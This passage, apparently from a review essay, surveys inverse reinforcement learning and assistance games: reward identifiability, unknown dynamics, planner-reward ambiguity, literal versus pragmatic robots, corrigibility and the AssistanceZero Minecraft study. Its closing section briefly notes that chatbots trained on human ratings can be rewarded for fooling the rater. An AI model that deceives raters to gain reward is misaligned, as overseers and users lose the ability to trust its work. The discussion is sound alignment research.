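The observer could also have discovered the mistake by watching the original agent in the new flat, where it would have taken no special interest in the door. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a general result of this kind in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). They considered two agents with the same reward function but different dynamics or discount factors. If two reward functions both fit both agents, the difference between them must be a shaping term in both environments. Cao and colleagues call a pair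 of environments "value-distinguishing" if only a constant difference can be a shaping term in both. For such a pair, watching both agents determines the reward function up to a constant. Many pairs should qualify, provided the actions have varied enough effects.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers algorithms for choosing environments when demonstrations are hard to collect, with guarantees about how many demonstrations the algorithms need. All of this helps an observer who knows how each environment works.

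### Opaque means as unknown dynamics

An observer who doesn't know the transition dynamics is in much the same position as the visitor to the bakery. The visitor can't work out how likely the baker would be to make a cut if he wanted uncracked loaves, because that depends on Q, and Q depends on what cutting does to a loaf. In Butterfill's terms, the visitor can't support premises 2 and 3.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy, and treats the environment's dynamics as part of that model. Inverse reinforcement learning inverts the model to infer rewards from a policy. An observer who doesn't know what the agent's actions do therefore doesn't know which model to invert.

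The two problems differ because a Markov decision problem comes with a list of states. It can represent a visitor who has thought of cracks but doesn't know that cutting prevents them, but it can't easily represent one who has never thought of cracks, because his list would leave out that state. Pointing is also hard to represent, because its effects depend on how the observer interprets it.

### Two buttons

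Suppose a drinks machine has two buttons, A and B. One delivers tea and the other coffee, but an observer doesn't know which is which. Every morning a woman presses A and leaves with a covered cup. She presumably prefers whichever drink A delivers.

To put numbers on this, say that her preferred drink has a reward of 2 and the other has a reward of 0. If she knows what the buttons do, she presses the one for her preferred drink with a probability of 0.88. There are four possibilities:

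| She prefers | A delivers | Probability of pressing A | Probability of pressing A ten times running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Tea | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Coffee | Coffee | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Tea | Coffee | 0.12 | Less than one in a billion |
| Coffee | Tea | 0.12 | Less than one in a billion |

After ten mornings the observer can be almost certain that the woman is getting the drink she likes, but he still can't tell which drink that is. Each press is equally probable under the first two rows, so a thousand more mornings wouldn't help him decide between them.

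The observer's conclusion depends on his initial beliefs. If he thought tea and coffee were equally likely to be her favourite, and gave "A delivers tea" a probability of 0.8, he would end up 0.8 confident that she prefers tea. If he had no idea which button delivers which drink, his opinion about her taste wouldn't change.

He can still predict that she will press A tomorrow, or press it for her. His ignorance matters when the machine breaks down and he offers to make her a drink in the kitchen.

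Seeing the woman use a second machine wouldn't help the observer if he didn't know what its buttons did either. Suppose an engineer swaps the connections, and both the woman and the observer know about it. She starts pressing B. She would do this if she liked tea and B now delivered tea, but also if she liked coffee and B now delivered coffee. Cao and colleagues' result doesn't apply, because the observer doesn't know the dynamics of either machine.

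If the lid falls off her cup and the observer sees tea, he learns that button A delivers tea. But her choice depends on what she *thinks* it delivers. She may be new to the office and have misread the buttons, or she may be fetching drinks for somebody else and never look inside the cup. If the observer is 0.9 confident that she is right about the button, and had no prior opinion about her taste, he should be 0.9 confident that she prefers tea. He can be more confident if he knows that she drinks from the cup every morning, because she has had many chances to find out what the button delivers.

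He could also learn what she believes about the machine without learning what it does. If she has written "tea" on button A, he has good evidence that she wants tea, even if the label is wrong. He needs to know her beliefs about the dynamics to infer her goal, but he needs to know the real dynamics to help her get tea.

He can easily resolve the ambiguity if he gets to watch her choose between an open teapot and an open coffee pot. Once he knows that she likes tea, he can infer from her pressing A that she thinks A delivers it. The father at the bus stop learned about tipping prams in a similar way, because the stranger's smile had already given him evidence of her goal.

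### Estimating rewards and dynamics together

Herman and colleagues' 2016 paper distinguished three unknowns: the agent's reward function, the agent's beliefs about the dynamics, and the real dynamics. An agent's choices depend on the first two, while what happens after each choice depends on the real dynamics. The probability of a whole demonstration therefore contains two kinds of factor:

π(a | s), which depends on the reward and on the agent's beliefs

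P(s′ | s, a), which depends on the real dynamics

Their algorithm begins with a rough estimate of the dynamics from the moves it has data on. It computes the policy an agent with the current estimates would follow and how probable the demonstrations would be under that policy, then adjusts all the estimates slightly to make the demonstrations more probable. It repeats this until the estimates settle.

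This is useful because an expert's demonstrations show only what happens when someone acts sensibly. A driver who always goes around a wood never shows an observer what happens when someone drives through it. But her detour suggests that the wood is slow to cross, if the observer has some reason to think she doesn't just dislike trees.

Herman and colleagues tested the algorithm with a simulated agent on a grid made from a satellite image. The agent could stay put or move in one of four directions. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest. The reward was higher on light-coloured squares, such as roads, and at a goal. The algorithm had to learn the weights of these two features and 45 numbers describing the dynamics. It needed fewer demonstrations than two existing methods, and its estimates also worked better when transferred to a second image.

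In this test the observer could see where each move led, and Herman and colleagues assumed that the agent knew the true dynamics. They had formulated the problem of an agent with mistaken beliefs, but their experiment didn't include such an agent. In the drinks machine example, this would mean that the observer could see what was in each cup and the woman knew what the buttons did.

Without such an assumption, it is hard to separate what an agent wants from what it expects. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that a program fitted to an expert's actions would both raise its estimate of the reward those actions earned and attribute more optimistic beliefs to the expert. Someone who goes to a casino every week might love gambling or might wrongly expect to win. Without some constraint on both estimates, the program can't distinguish "truly high reward"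 from "falsely optimistic dynamics".

### Learning what an agent believes

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method that first infers what people believe about the dynamics, or the effects of their actions, from their errors in tasks whose reward is already known. It then uses those beliefs to interpret what they do when the reward is unknown. The method assumes that people act nearly optimally given their beliefs, that these beliefs stay the same from task to task, and that the real dynamics are known or can be learned separately.

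The algorithm searches for one set of beliefs that makes the person's actions probable in all the training tasks. Each task has its own Q values, and the equation for Q ties them to the task's known reward and the shared beliefs. A single task isn't enough because, if someone is trying to reach a particular square, the belief that every action takes her straight there would account for anything she does. That belief can't explain why she acts differently to reach other squares. Reddy and colleagues sometimes also assumed that people expect only results that some action could really produce.

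The first test was a larger version of the two-button case. A simulated user pressed four buttons to move around a grid of 49 squares, but was mistaken about which button did what. Each square was the target of a different task, and the program received 1,000 demonstrations of each task it trained on. It recovered the user's beliefs more accurately when it trained on more tasks. It also did much better when the user mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere than when the confusion varied from square to square.

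They then compared ways of learning what such a user wanted. Ordinary IRL, which assumed that the user knew what the buttons did, failed. A version of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues say their own method could in principle work without known rewards, but that in practice the right beliefs are then usually too hard to learn.

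They also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed. Using 100 random versions of the game's physics, the program inferred that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. To help them, it then calculated where each key press would have taken the craft under the slower physics, and chose the action that would bring the craft closest to that point in the actual game.

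Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. They landed successfully far more often with help and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The program's model of the players was clearly useful, but the players may not have held the beliefs it attributed to them. People who understood the game perfectly but reacted slowly might also play as if it were slower. Reddy and colleagues similarly suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too demanding. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help any player. To separate these explanations, the researchers could have added a third condition in which the program slowed the craft without modeling the player's beliefs.

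### Planners and rewards

All these methods assume that the agent more or less pursues what it values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without that assumption. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a reward function into a policy. A person's planner includes all of their good sense, biases and mistakes. We observe the combined result of planner and reward, and they argue that we can't separate the two from behaviour alone.

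Suppose everyone knows that A delivers tea, including the woman, and she always presses A. Each of these pairs fits:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the drink she likes more | Tea scores higher |
| Chooses the drink she likes less | Coffee scores higher |
| Presses A whatever she likes | Everything scores 0 |
| Does whatever scores highest at that moment | Pressing A scores 1 and pressing B scores 0 |

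Likewise, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, even if it is only one that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour anyway. A helper who relied on behaviour alone could therefore do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

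Watching the woman in more situations or asking her what she likes doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what she would do and say in every situation. A woman who always chose what she liked less could also always say the opposite of what she felt.

An unknown planner and unknown dynamics can lead to the same mistake. The observer gets the woman's taste backwards if he is wrong about either which button delivers tea or whether she chooses what she likes. But he can find out about the button by pressing it himself. Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer complete knowledge of the environment, and the planner is still unknown. The woman may also have false beliefs about the button. Armstrong and Mindermann treat false beliefs as one of the planner's shortcomings, but, as with the button, the observer can get evidence about them, in this case by finding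 out what she has seen. He still has to assume that she learns from what she sees.

They use a poker game to illustrate how beliefs and desires can compensate for each other. Alice has a full house, and Bob, who has been betting confidently, can win only with an unlikely hand, four tens. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, going by the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think from his manner that he has the four tens. We might be able to tell which by inspecting the process in Alice's head, but only if we already knew what its parts stood for.

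### Whether simplicity can choose between them

Some of these pairs look contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't exclude them by preferring the simplest explanation. They measure how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

They first argue that the contrived pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits could be. Any pair that fits produces the behaviour once we apply its planner to its reward, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. We can build the contrived pairs from the behaviour with only a few extra instructions. For example, "she does all this and values nothing" is hardly longer than "she does all this". Similarly, reversing both a person's planner and her reward adds very little length, so simplicity can hardly distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

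Second, the pair we would consider reasonable is probably not among the simplest, because it has to specify how large each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account would have to separate how much people liked chocolate from how much the irrelevant number had influenced them. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and even in one person over time.

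The second part is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. Even if a reasonable pair is very complex, there may be nothing simpler that produces the same behaviour. If people do act by planning towards things they value, the shortest program that imitates them might contain something like the right planner and reward. The contrived pairs would then be slightly longer than the right one, and a slight difference can matter. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less probable.

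But we don't know that people work like that. The shortest program that imitates a human brain might have many interacting parts, none of which is clearly a planner or a reward. We couldn't then use the program's length to decide which parts to count as the person's values and which as her mistakes.

Two physical theories that make the same predictions are equally good for many purposes, but two accounts of the woman that both predict "she presses A" could lead a helper to bring her different drinks. This difference is a response to a related objection, that the argument would also make simplicity useless in physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and someone could invent a contrived pair of those too, yet few people conclude that physicists should give up on simplicity.

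Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that preferences can be inferred with a small number of "normative assumptions" about what people value and how sensibly they act. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they infer preferences all the time and often agree. Butterfill's fourth premise, about what agents of a given type typically find desirable, could serve as a normative assumption.

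*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) offers a practical way to supply such assumptions. It trains a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of people's behaviour paired with the rewards they were pursuing. Researchers don't have to specify how people plan, but they do need the correct rewards for the training examples, which they could perhaps get by giving people a task and assuming that they try to do it. The method also assumes that people make similar mistakes when they pursue their own goals.

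### When the model of the agent is wrong

An observer may have to use a model of the agent that she knows is only roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two difficulties in inferring rewards from behaviour. Partial identifiability means that several reward functions fit the behaviour, even if the model is correct. Misspecification means that the model is wrong, so the reward function that fits best may not be the agent's.

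The drinks machine shows how serious misspecification can be. If the observer wrongly assumes that A delivers coffee, he becomes more confident each morning that the woman prefers it. More data would help if his only problem were noise, but here it strengthens his mistake.

Skalse and Abate had already observed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the standard models are wrong in most applications, and set out to find exactly which errors each model can tolerate. They mention earlier work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan on observers who are wrong about which options the agent had. This mistake is also a familiar way for premise 3 to fail. If the machine had run out of coffee, an observer could learn little about the woman's taste from her choice of tea.

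Estimating people's behaviour more accurately doesn't correct a wrong model of how they choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that if people don't choose as the model assumes, the calculation still gives a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the one they have. The observer couldn't tell from the result alone that it was wrong.

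*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an observer can do without settling every unknown. It considers an AI system whose model of the world we can only partly infer from its actions, and tries to work out which actions remain possible when the system's circumstances change, given all the models it might have. Similarly, an observer in the office who can't tell whether the woman would choose tea or coffee from open pots could plan for both.

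*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes the assumption that the agent already knows what it is doing. It studies an observer who has to infer the rewards of an agent that is still learning, and proves guarantees for several ways of doing so. A newcomer who tries both buttons, looks in both cups and then settles on A may be more informative than a colleague who has pressed A for years. If the observer has also seen the drinks, he has good reason to think the newcomer chose A for what it delivers.

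Inferring beliefs and rewards together remains difficult. *MA-UITD* (2026) estimates the rewards of several interacting agents from recordings of their behaviour. It first estimates what the agents expect, then uses those expectations to infer their rewards, and it leaves joint inference to future work. It also warns that recordings contain little evidence about rewards in situations the agents never entered, so estimates for those situations depend largely on the method's assumptions.

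## Learning what someone values by acting with them

The observer at the drinks machine could only watch the woman press A. If he were helping her, she could show him what she likes, and he could try a button himself or ask. Computer scientists model this kind of help as an assistance game, in which a human and a machine share a reward function that only the human knows at the start.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the game of the same name and described two problems with using ordinary IRL to build a helpful robot. A robot that learns coffee is rewarding by watching someone's morning routine might come to want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have it. IRL also assumes that people do a task efficiently, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot how to do it. A good teacher would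 explain the steps and show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee.

### The rules of the game

An assistance game consists of:

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player;
- transition dynamics, which now depend on what both players do;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which gives both players the same reward for a state and a pair of actions;
- a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know;
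- a discount factor.

The parameter θ stands for what the human wants. She learns its value at the start, but the robot doesn't. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. The robot can base its decisions only on the states and actions it has seen, not on the rewards.

The human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, though the rules require neither. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that the human has an incentive to behave informatively because this makes the robot more helpful. A related 2014 model by Alan Fern and colleagues treats the human as part of the robot's environment, so it leaves out the human's incentive to teach.

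That incentive depends on the two players having the same interests. An employee who has to demonstrate his job to the robot that will replace him may prefer to demonstrate it badly. The game also assumes that the human knows exactly what she wants and never changes her mind. If she is undecided, like a father who can't choose between this bus and the next one, there is no θ yet for the robot to infer.

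### One decision-maker instead of two

Games in which two players have different information are usually very hard to solve, because each player may have to consider everything the other might have seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game is easier to solve, since θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't.

Their proof replaces the two players with an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, she tells the robot what to do and gives the human a list of instructions, such as "if you want tea, press A; if you want coffee, press B". The human follows the instruction that applies. Because the coordinator knows the list, she can use Bayes' rule to infer from the human's action what the human probably wants.

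The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which a single agent must act without seeing the whole situation. The players can therefore act optimally using only the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ, regardless of how the robot arrived at those beliefs.

Even so, with ten possible goals and five possible actions, the coordinator has 5¹⁰ lists to choose from at each step, or almost ten million. Because the human has full information, the method in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) can reduce the work by an exponential factor. It also allows for a human who isn't perfectly rational.

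Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the solution assumes we could program both players to follow an agreed policy. Real kitchens have no coordinator to do this, and it is clearly impossible when one player is a person. The solution shows the best that a pair could do, but not how a particular person and robot would come to do it.

### Why the human shouldn't act as if she were alone

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to illustrate the value of teaching. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers all values of θ equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

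Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expected her to act this way would infer from two staples that θ was below 0.5, and 0.25 on average. It would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot will conclude that she values them equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

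In general, if she makes two staples they end up with 92 staples, and if she makes one of each they end up with 51 of both. One of each is therefore better when:

92(1 − θ) < 51, or θ > 41/92 ≈ 0.45

The same reasoning for paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92, or about 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. So acting as if you were alone isn't always the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects you to act that way.

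Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this idea on a simulated grid. In the first half of each game, a demonstrator steered the robot while the robot estimated the reward function with a standard IRL method. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and steered itself. An "expert" demonstrator collected as much reward as possible. An "instructive" one also tried to make its path resemble what the robot would expect from someone with the true reward function. In one example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The instructive demonstrator visited both good areas.

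They compared the two demonstrators on 500 random sets of reward parameters, using reward functions with either three or ten features. The robot did better after the instructive demonstrations on all three measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for each). One measure was regret, the value the robot loses by pursuing its estimate of the reward function instead of the true one. The large F values show that the advantage was very consistent, but they don't measure how much more reward the robot earned.

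Regret also depended on how rational the robot expected the demonstrator to be, and was lowest when it expected fairly rational but not perfect behaviour. A robot learns nothing from a path if it expects random behaviour, and if it expects perfection it can't distinguish between the many reward functions that have the same best path.

Both demonstrators were computer programs, and the instructive one had information about how the robot learned, which a person would have to work out. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) suggests that with more complicated robots, people might find it easier just to do the task well, because teaching optimally requires thinking about how the robot learns as well as about the task.

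### Sharing a goal without knowing what it is

A robot in an assistance game shares the human's goal from the first move, but it cannot use your-goal-is-my-goal to learn what that goal is. That inference starts from knowledge of one's own goal, which the father at the bus stop had. The robot knows only that it is supposed to want whatever the human wants, so reasoning like the father would only lead it to conclude that her goal is to get whatever she wants, which it already knew.

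The robot shares the human's goal without knowing what it is, like the man who walked into the kitchen and forgot that he had come for the scissors. It has to learn the goal from its initial beliefs about θ and from what the human does. Sharing the goal helps indirectly, because it gives the human a reason to make her actions informative.

The human *can* use your-goal-is-my-goal to interpret the robot. Suppose she wants coffee and the robot pours vinegar into the coffee machine. She may not know that vinegar removes limescale, but she knows what she wants and that the robot's job is to help her get it, so she can infer that the vinegar is meant to help with the coffee.

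Her inference is only as reliable as the robot's understanding of her goal, which a robot in an assistance game doesn't know at the start. If it thinks she probably wants a clean machine, the vinegar may be for cleaning rather than for making coffee. The robot may also be experimenting to find out what vinegar does, in which case she would learn something false about making coffee. Her inference is better grounded once the robot has had time to learn what she likes.

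### The two buttons again

Suppose a visitor to the office wants tea but has no idea which button delivers it. A colleague who knows the machine and knows that she wants tea offers to get her drink, and presses A. If he presses the right button with a probability of 0.88, as the woman did, the visitor should now be 0.88 confident that A delivers tea. If she is only 0.95 sure that he is getting the drink for her, and thinks that otherwise he would be equally likely to press either button, her confidence should be:

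0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.86

A robot in the visitor's place might share the woman's reward function but not know which drink she prefers or what the buttons do. When she presses A, the robot would still give "A delivers tea" and "she prefers tea" a probability of 0.5 each. An onlooker would do the same, so being her partner hasn't helped the robot interpret her action.

But the robot can do things an onlooker can't. If it presses A and tea comes out, and it assumes she knows the machine, it can be 0.88 confident that she prefers tea. If she has pressed A ten times, it can be almost certain. It could also ask her. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), the human and the learner act at the same time, and the learner's actions affect the situations the human faces. In the office, the robot could put out the open pots of tea and coffee itself.

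In their introduction, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot asking what the button with the "puffy steam symbol" is for. This robot doesn't strictly fit their definition of the game, in which the players know the transition dynamics, meaning how actions change the state of the world. To explain why the robot would ask, we would have to add what the button does to the things it doesn't know.

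### Do people teach?

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) analyses data from an experiment that Mark Ho and colleagues published in 2016. Sixty people recruited online moved around an on-screen grid. Reaching a goal square earned 10 points. Tiles came in three other colours, each either safe or carrying a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants received two cents for each point.

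Half the conditions concerned doing and half concerned showing. In the doing conditions, participants earned points only for their own moves. In the showing conditions, they also learned that another person would watch their demonstration and then act on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. Participants in the showing conditions were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles more than once, as we would expect if they were trying to show which colours were safe.

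A robot that learns from people therefore has to decide whether they are teaching. Milli and Dragan call people *literal* if they just pursue the reward and *pedagogic* if they choose actions that would inform a robot. A *literal robot* assumes that people are literal. I will call a robot *pragmatic* if it assumes that people are pedagogic, much as infants are thought to do after an ostensive cue.

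One of their examples is a robot that needs to know whether it may walk on the grass. Suppose a literal person walks on the grass half the time if it is allowed, while a pedagogic person always does so, to show that it is allowed. Both keep to the pavement if it isn't. If the robot initially thinks the two possibilities equally likely and sees someone on the pavement, a literal robot gives "grass is allowed" a probability of:

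(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 1/3

A pragmatic robot gives it a probability of 0. This is correct if the person was teaching, but if the person was literal and happened to choose the pavement, the robot will be certain of something that may be false.

Milli and Dragan prove that wrongly assuming that people teach is never better than wrongly assuming that they don't. Their ranking of the four pairs, from best to worst with ties allowed, is:

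1. pedagogic human, pragmatic robot
2. pedagogic human, literal robot
3. literal human, literal robot
4. literal human, pragmatic robot

A pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot do at least as well as a pedagogic human and a literal robot, because the pragmatic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic human. The second pair does at least as well as a literal human and a literal robot, because the pedagogic human has adapted to the literal robot. This third pair does at least as well as a literal human and a pragmatic robot, because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human.

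The pragmatic robot did even worse on the experimental data. It was slightly less accurate than the literal robot at identifying the reward function even when people were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't significant. The model of a literal person fitted 89.7% of the people who weren't teaching, but the model of a pedagogic person fitted only 70.0% of those who were. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That would still have left the pragmatic robot ahead, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

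A model that predicted people's behaviour better didn't help the robot infer their goals. Milli and Dragan point out that predicting actions and inferring goals are different tasks. A model can improve by predicting more accurately how often people take an action that only one goal would explain, but the robot could already identify the goal from that action. The same model may be worse for an action that fits two goals, where the robot most needs help.

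### When a literal robot can't be corrected

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend pragmatic robots by showing that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to get what she wants. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The human wants one of two shapes. The "wide" shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. (The names are mine.)

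Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2. The human wants it and puts her block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted the wide shape would always do this, and that someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time:

P(wide | side) = (1 × 0.2) / (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3

So it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put hers on top, it would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape and would have completed it. The same thing happens whenever its initial probability for the wide shape is below 1/3, however rational it thinks she is.

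A pragmatic robot considers what someone who wanted the tall shape would do if she were thinking about the robot. She would put her block on top, because this makes her goal unmistakable without reducing her reward. If the human puts her block at the side instead, the robot infers that she wants the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result in one round whenever every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the human's reward. The proof doesn't cover the office-supplies game, because the human sometimes had to give up some reward to make herself understood.

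The block example also shows what happens if people don't use the code. Suppose that 20% of people want the wide shape and 80% want the tall one, and that everyone otherwise chooses perfectly. The pairs would then build the wrong shape this often:

| | Person acts as if alone | Person signals |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 20% | 20% |
| Pragmatic robot | 40% | 0% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it fails everyone who wants the wide one. The pragmatic robot gets every shape right if people signal, but if they don't, it misreads half of those who want the tall shape. These figures are consistent with Milli and Dragan's ranking.

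Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. This is true in their example, because anyone who learns the code can get either shape from the pragmatic robot, while nobody can get the wide shape from the literal one. Whether the added control is worth the extra mistakes depends on how quickly people would learn the code, which we don't yet know because the results come from proofs and calculations.

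### Developing a code by trial and error

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies partners who start with no shared code and play many rounds. In each round the human sees her current preference, which may have changed, and acts. The assistant sees her action, responds, and then sees the reward they both receive. The robot in the original game couldn't use this information. The assistant can find out which responses to her actions tend to work, though it never learns the preference itself.

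The benchmark is the best fixed pair of rules the two could have followed, one for how the human acts on each preference and one for how the assistant responds to each action. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms whose average reward in the long run is at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what this pair would earn. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Ignoring minor terms, halving the average shortfall from the 63% level takes 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the partners agree in advance on how to translate sequences of the human's actions into rules for the assistant.

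This guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too. She has to calculate what both partners should do and then do her part, which few people would manage. Her preferences can change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does, so the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant that influences what people want. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what the partners can learn without this restriction.

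### Inferring a goal from a request

People can also say what they want done. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, studied how much this helps someone watching a pair cooperate. They showed 120 people animations of a human and a robot in a maze. The human was trying to get one of four coloured gems, some behind locked doors. The robot could fetch keys and unlock doors but couldn't pick up gems. Half the participants also saw a request the human made at the start, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?"

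Each participant watched 10 of the 20 animations and judged several times which gems the pair might be after. The table shows the average probability their answers assigned to the correct gem.

| | Before anyone moved | Middle judgement | Last judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the request | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Without the request | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

The request helped people most at the start, when those without it could only guess. In one maze, the human could reach the green gem alone, and the red gem was closer to the red door, so asking the robot to unlock the blue door suggested that she wanted the blue or yellow gem. This is teleological inference applied to a request, since people considered which goals would have made the request sensible.

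Ying and colleagues compared these judgements with a Bayesian model that treats the pair as a single agent with one goal and one plan. A language model, GPT-3, estimates how likely the request would be under each plan. The Bayesian model's estimates correlated closely with people's judgements, both with the request (R = 0.965) and without it (R = 0.925). When people saw the request but the model did not use it, the correlation fell to 0.87. Ying and colleagues note that the model can be wrong when someone behaves inefficiently, for example by standing still for a few extra steps.

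The participants were onlookers who knew what keys and doors do. A request to use an unfamiliar means would be less helpful. If the woman at the drinks machine says "press A for me" and the robot doesn't know what button A does, it won't learn which drink she likes, as it would if she said "get me some tea".

### Building a house together

Until recently, researchers had mostly studied assistance games with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It takes place in a version of the building game Minecraft, where a person can see a plan of a house and the assistant can't. They both gain a point for each correct change to the blocks and lose a point for each incorrect one.

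Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which produced assistants that built little or nothing. Without the plan, an assistant gets most of its early blocks wrong, so it soon learns not to build. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next action, and the assistant uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of moves. In one set of simulations, this assistant built about 27% of the house, and the simulated person had to place or break 158 blocks instead of 200.

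The assistant had to practise with simulated people, and those that only tried to maximize reward were poor substitutes for real ones. They finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. The best results came from combining reward-maximizing planning with imitation of five people whom Laidlaw and colleagues had recorded, half the time with a human assistant. Such recordings may make it unnecessary to choose between literal and pragmatic robots. If people teach when they have an assistant, the simulated people can learn to do so too, without anyone specifying how.

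Sixteen people then tried the assistant. After a practice round, each built the same house four times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that mainly imitated people, and with an expert human player. The order varied, and participants weren't told which assistant was which. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

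Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the others. This would have annoyed someone who wanted only that block gone, but people building houses usually want level walls.

Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chatbots in a similar way. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings, which can reward a chatbot for fooling the rater. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the house matches the plan, not on whether the person thinks it does. But the researchers could calculate that reward only because they had chosen the plan themselves. The participants could see the plan throughout, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted. The assistant also knew what placing or breaking a block would do.
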